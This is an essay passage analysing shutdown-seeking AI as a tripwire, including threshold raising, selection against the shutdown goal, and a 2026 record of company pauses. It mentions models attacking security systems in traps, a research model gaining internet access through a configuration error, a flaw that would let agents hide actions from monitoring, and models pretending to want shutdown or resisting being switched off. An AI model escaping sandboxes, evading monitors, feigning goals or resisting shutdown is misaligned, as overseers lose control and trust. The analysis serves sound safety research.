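When a fairly weak model in the locked room shuts itself down, it protects nobody directly, because it could not have done much harm. The shutdown only gives its developers information. Conitzer's theorem assumes that they then immediately stop creating stronger AI, but they may have strong reasons to continue. They have paid to train a model they hoped to sell, that model has shut itself down, and a competitor may be close behind.

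### Raising the bar

Conitzer worries that developers would simply turn the AI back on and make it a little harder for it to shut down. Suppose they think hacking ability becomes dangerous at a score somewhere between 6 and 10, with every point in that range equally likely, and they first set the score needed for shutdown at 5. A model that scores 5.5 shuts itself down. The developers raise the requirement to 6, and the next model, at 6.2, shuts itself down too. They raise it to 7 and, after another shutdown, to 8. When the requirement is 5 or 6, any dangerous model can shut itself down. At 7, there is a 25 per cent chance that models become dangerous before they can do so, and at 8 the chance is 50 per cent.

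The shutdowns may encourage developers to keep going. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 7, and the third model to shut down scored 7.3. It was dangerous, but it went straight to the shutdown button. Its developers have now seen three harmless shutdowns and may conclude that the alarm is too sensitive. But harmless shutdowns are weak evidence of where danger begins, because a dangerous model that shuts down as intended also does no damage.

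Developers might investigate each shutdown and address the specific capability that caused it. Conitzer still expects things to go wrong eventually, for example when a dangerous capability emerges that nobody anticipated. He also fears an arms race over who is comfortable taking bigger risks. He notes that similar concerns apply to any safety method that relies on shutting an AI down when people detect something worrying. But the pressure to take risks may be greater here, because developers can't keep using an AI that keeps switching itself off, as they could if they ignored an ordinary warning.

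### Learning from a shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson are more hopeful about repeated attempts. They write that if an AI shuts down immediately without doing what people want, its developers aren't yet good enough at designing its environment and should be relieved that it only wanted to shut down. Developers can learn from each failure and improve their designs as their AIs improve. They could also get help with new environments from shutdown-seeking AIs they have already vetted.

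This view is easier to reconcile with Conitzer's once we see that the developers change different things. When Goldstein and Robinson's AI draws disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, the developers make misbehaving a worse route to shutdown than drawing the animals. Hacking its way to shutdown remains as easy for the AI as before. Conitzer's developers make that hacking harder, which narrows the gap between the ability the AI needs to shut itself down and the ability it needs to do harm.

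Conitzer accepts that a restart might make sense if developers first studied what had happened and learned something that made them comfortable proceeding. What they need to learn depends on how the AI got out. If it found the answer to a puzzle online, they can replace the puzzle with an equally hard one. If it had the skill to solve the puzzle, they need evidence from outside the locked room that this much skill is harmless, because its behavior in the room shows only that its goal was to shut down.

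They could also make the skill less dangerous by strengthening the outer sandbox. Suppose the exit requires a score of 5, an AI can do harm at 8, and better defences raise the harm threshold to 9.5. The developers could then raise the exit requirement to 6.5 and keep their margin of 3 points. If they raised it without improving the defences, they would halve the margin. This works only for harms that the new defences prevent. Isolating computers more thoroughly, for example, doesn't protect anyone from an AI that manipulates the people who read its answers.

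Developers are more likely to apply such a standard if they adopt it before they have a shutdown to explain away. OpenAI has a similar rule for its most serious monitoring alarms, which page its safety, security and research teams. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A shutdown-seeking AI that sets off the alarm has already shut itself down, so the equivalent rule would be to leave it off until somebody can show that a restart is safe.

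### Which models stay on

Developers may replace a model that shut itself down with one that stayed on. But a model can stay on because it lacks the skill to shut itself down or because it doesn't have shutdown as a goal, so replacing models this way selects for both traits.

In the comments under Goldstein and Robinson's draft, Gwern raised the problem of selection among AIs that train new models, which may train others in turn. Gwern wrote that any model without the wish to shut down "will be highly selected for", even if no human is trying to disable the safety mechanism. Gwern added that humans would make tremendous efforts to disable it, for instance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

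Suppose developers have 100 candidate models, of which 80 want to shut down and 20 don't. Half of each group can open the exit. In each round the developers discard the models that shut down and train the others further, which gives the skill to half of those that still lacked it. The following models remain:

| | Want shutdown, can't open the exit | Don't want shutdown, can't open the exit | Don't want shutdown, can open the exit | Total |
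|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| After round 2 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 40 |

The share of models without the goal rises from 20 per cent at the start to 33 per cent after one round and 50 per cent after two. After a third round only 30 models remain, and 20 of them lack the goal. Worse, all the remaining models that can open the exit lack the goal. There are 15 such models among the 40 left after round 2, so if the developers release the most capable of the 40, they will probably pick one of the 15.

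Something similar could happen while developers train a single model. An AI that shuts down halfway through a task earns no reward for finishing it, so training that rewards finished tasks may gradually weaken its goal of shutting down. Its developers would see it work for longer and might mistake this for progress.

Developers can counteract this selection by checking the goal after every round. If they gave all 60 survivors of round 1 easy access to the shutdown button, the 40 that want to shut down would press it, and the developers could discard the rest. They would still miss any model that was only pretending to want shutdown. They could also base their next models on the training methods that produced the models that shut down, since those methods are the most likely to have instilled the goal.

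### When the alarm comes late

An AI may also shut itself down after people have come to depend on it. Conitzer, for example, describes an AI that works well for years before it finds a way to shut down. People would then have a strong reason to turn it back on before they understood what had happened.

To prevent this, Conitzer prefers puzzles that an AI solves either right away or never. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of solving a slow puzzle in any given month. A one-week test has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of revealing this ability, but the AI has a 45 per cent chance of shutting itself down within five years. An AI that could solve the kind of puzzle Conitzer prefers would nearly always do so during the test, before anyone depended on it.

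A puzzle that guards the shutdown button may become easier if the world changes. Suppose the button is in a safe that uses a common type of encryption, and mathematicians publish a way to break it. Any AI, old or new, that can read and apply their paper can now open the safe. A shutdown that follows could be a true alarm, because the same paper may help an AI break into other systems that use the encryption. If someone had only leaked the combination to the safe, the developers could change it and restart the AI without reducing the safety margin. Either way, people who rely on the AI need a way to manage without it while the developers find out what happened.

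### Using the goal only in development

Developers can avoid this kind of dependence by following Goldstein and Robinson's plan to keep shutdown-seeking AIs in the laboratory and deploy AIs with other final goals. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this would give people many chances to build advanced AI without putting "all our eggs in one basket". They concede that the deployed systems have no tripwire.

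Changing an AI's goal also limits what developers can conclude from laboratory tests. If they train two AIs from the same base model and give only one a shutdown goal, that AI's failure to escape is some evidence that the other lacks the skill too. It is much weaker evidence about what the other AI would do with the skill, because the two have different goals.

The comparison becomes less informative after release, when the deployed AI may gain new tools or further training. Developers could recover part of the early warning by keeping the shutdown-seeking AI in the laboratory and giving it every update the deployed AI receives. If it shut itself down, they would know that the deployed AI might have become dangerous. But somebody would still have to switch off the deployed AI, which might have reasons to resist.

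### How companies have acted on their own thresholds

AI companies already have rules for what to do when a model becomes dangerously capable, and their past responses are the closest evidence of how people would react to this kind of alarm. Those responses all followed a capability that people measured or an incident they discovered, not a shutdown chosen by an AI.

The early rules were if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, explains that a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to delay development or deployment if necessary. He calls the capability the tripwire. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would establish similar ones.

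Karnofsky proposed six tripwires, including the ability to guide a non-expert through making a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon and the ability to automate AI research. He looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or at least a non-trivial chance of causing more than $100 billion, because the protections could be costly too. For each tripwire he wanted a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that developers could run in principle. If a model did well on that test, developers would have no practical way left to show that it lacked the capability. Karnofsky wrote that they should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model had the capability.

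An if-then commitment requires much less than Conitzer's theorem, because developers who keep one may build stronger models as soon as their protections are ready. Even this has proved hard to promise. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had previously committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its ability to manage them. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

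On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability for its forthcoming model Astra. Critical is the highest threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

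By then OpenAI was already responding to the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment, and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI chose to take these steps before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold.

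The pause was short, however, and OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it published *Path to Astra* (2026), in which it named Astra its first Critical model and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the release began on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

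OpenAI had some evidence that the new safeguards worked, though it came from the company's own tests of its own model. OpenAI built traps, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never tried. Developers of a shutdown-seeking AI would also have to make sure that training against break-outs didn't discourage it from using its exits.

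In August, while OpenAI was applying its Preparedness Framework, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it. The changes OpenAI described at the time added requirements, so they did not lower the standard in the way Conitzer fears, but a company that sets its own threshold can also change it.

Despite the August improvements, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. In Conitzer's terms, OpenAI was strengthening an outer sandbox, which is a sensible response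 to an escape. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's safeguards and found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also decided on 28 September to halt the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI said that models now need to pass a safety review before each new stage of development or deployment. But OpenAI had not stopped creating stronger models. By 1 December, AISI had already tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was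 faster than GPT-6 Astra at the simulated attack.

This record partly supports the premise that people stop. OpenAI paused several times at considerable cost, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent a pause. But the pauses in training lasted weeks, and the company itself decided when its protections were good enough. If a shutdown-seeking AI had sounded the alarm in August, a similar response might have been enough for a false alarm or a danger that better security could contain. It would not have met Conitzer's assumption that developers immediately stop creating stronger AI.

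Anthropic has since slowed down without any alarm. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

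On the same day, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that would require developers to show their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. Amodei likewise called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such rules could reduce the pressure on each company to restart before its rivals catch up. Amodei still considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.
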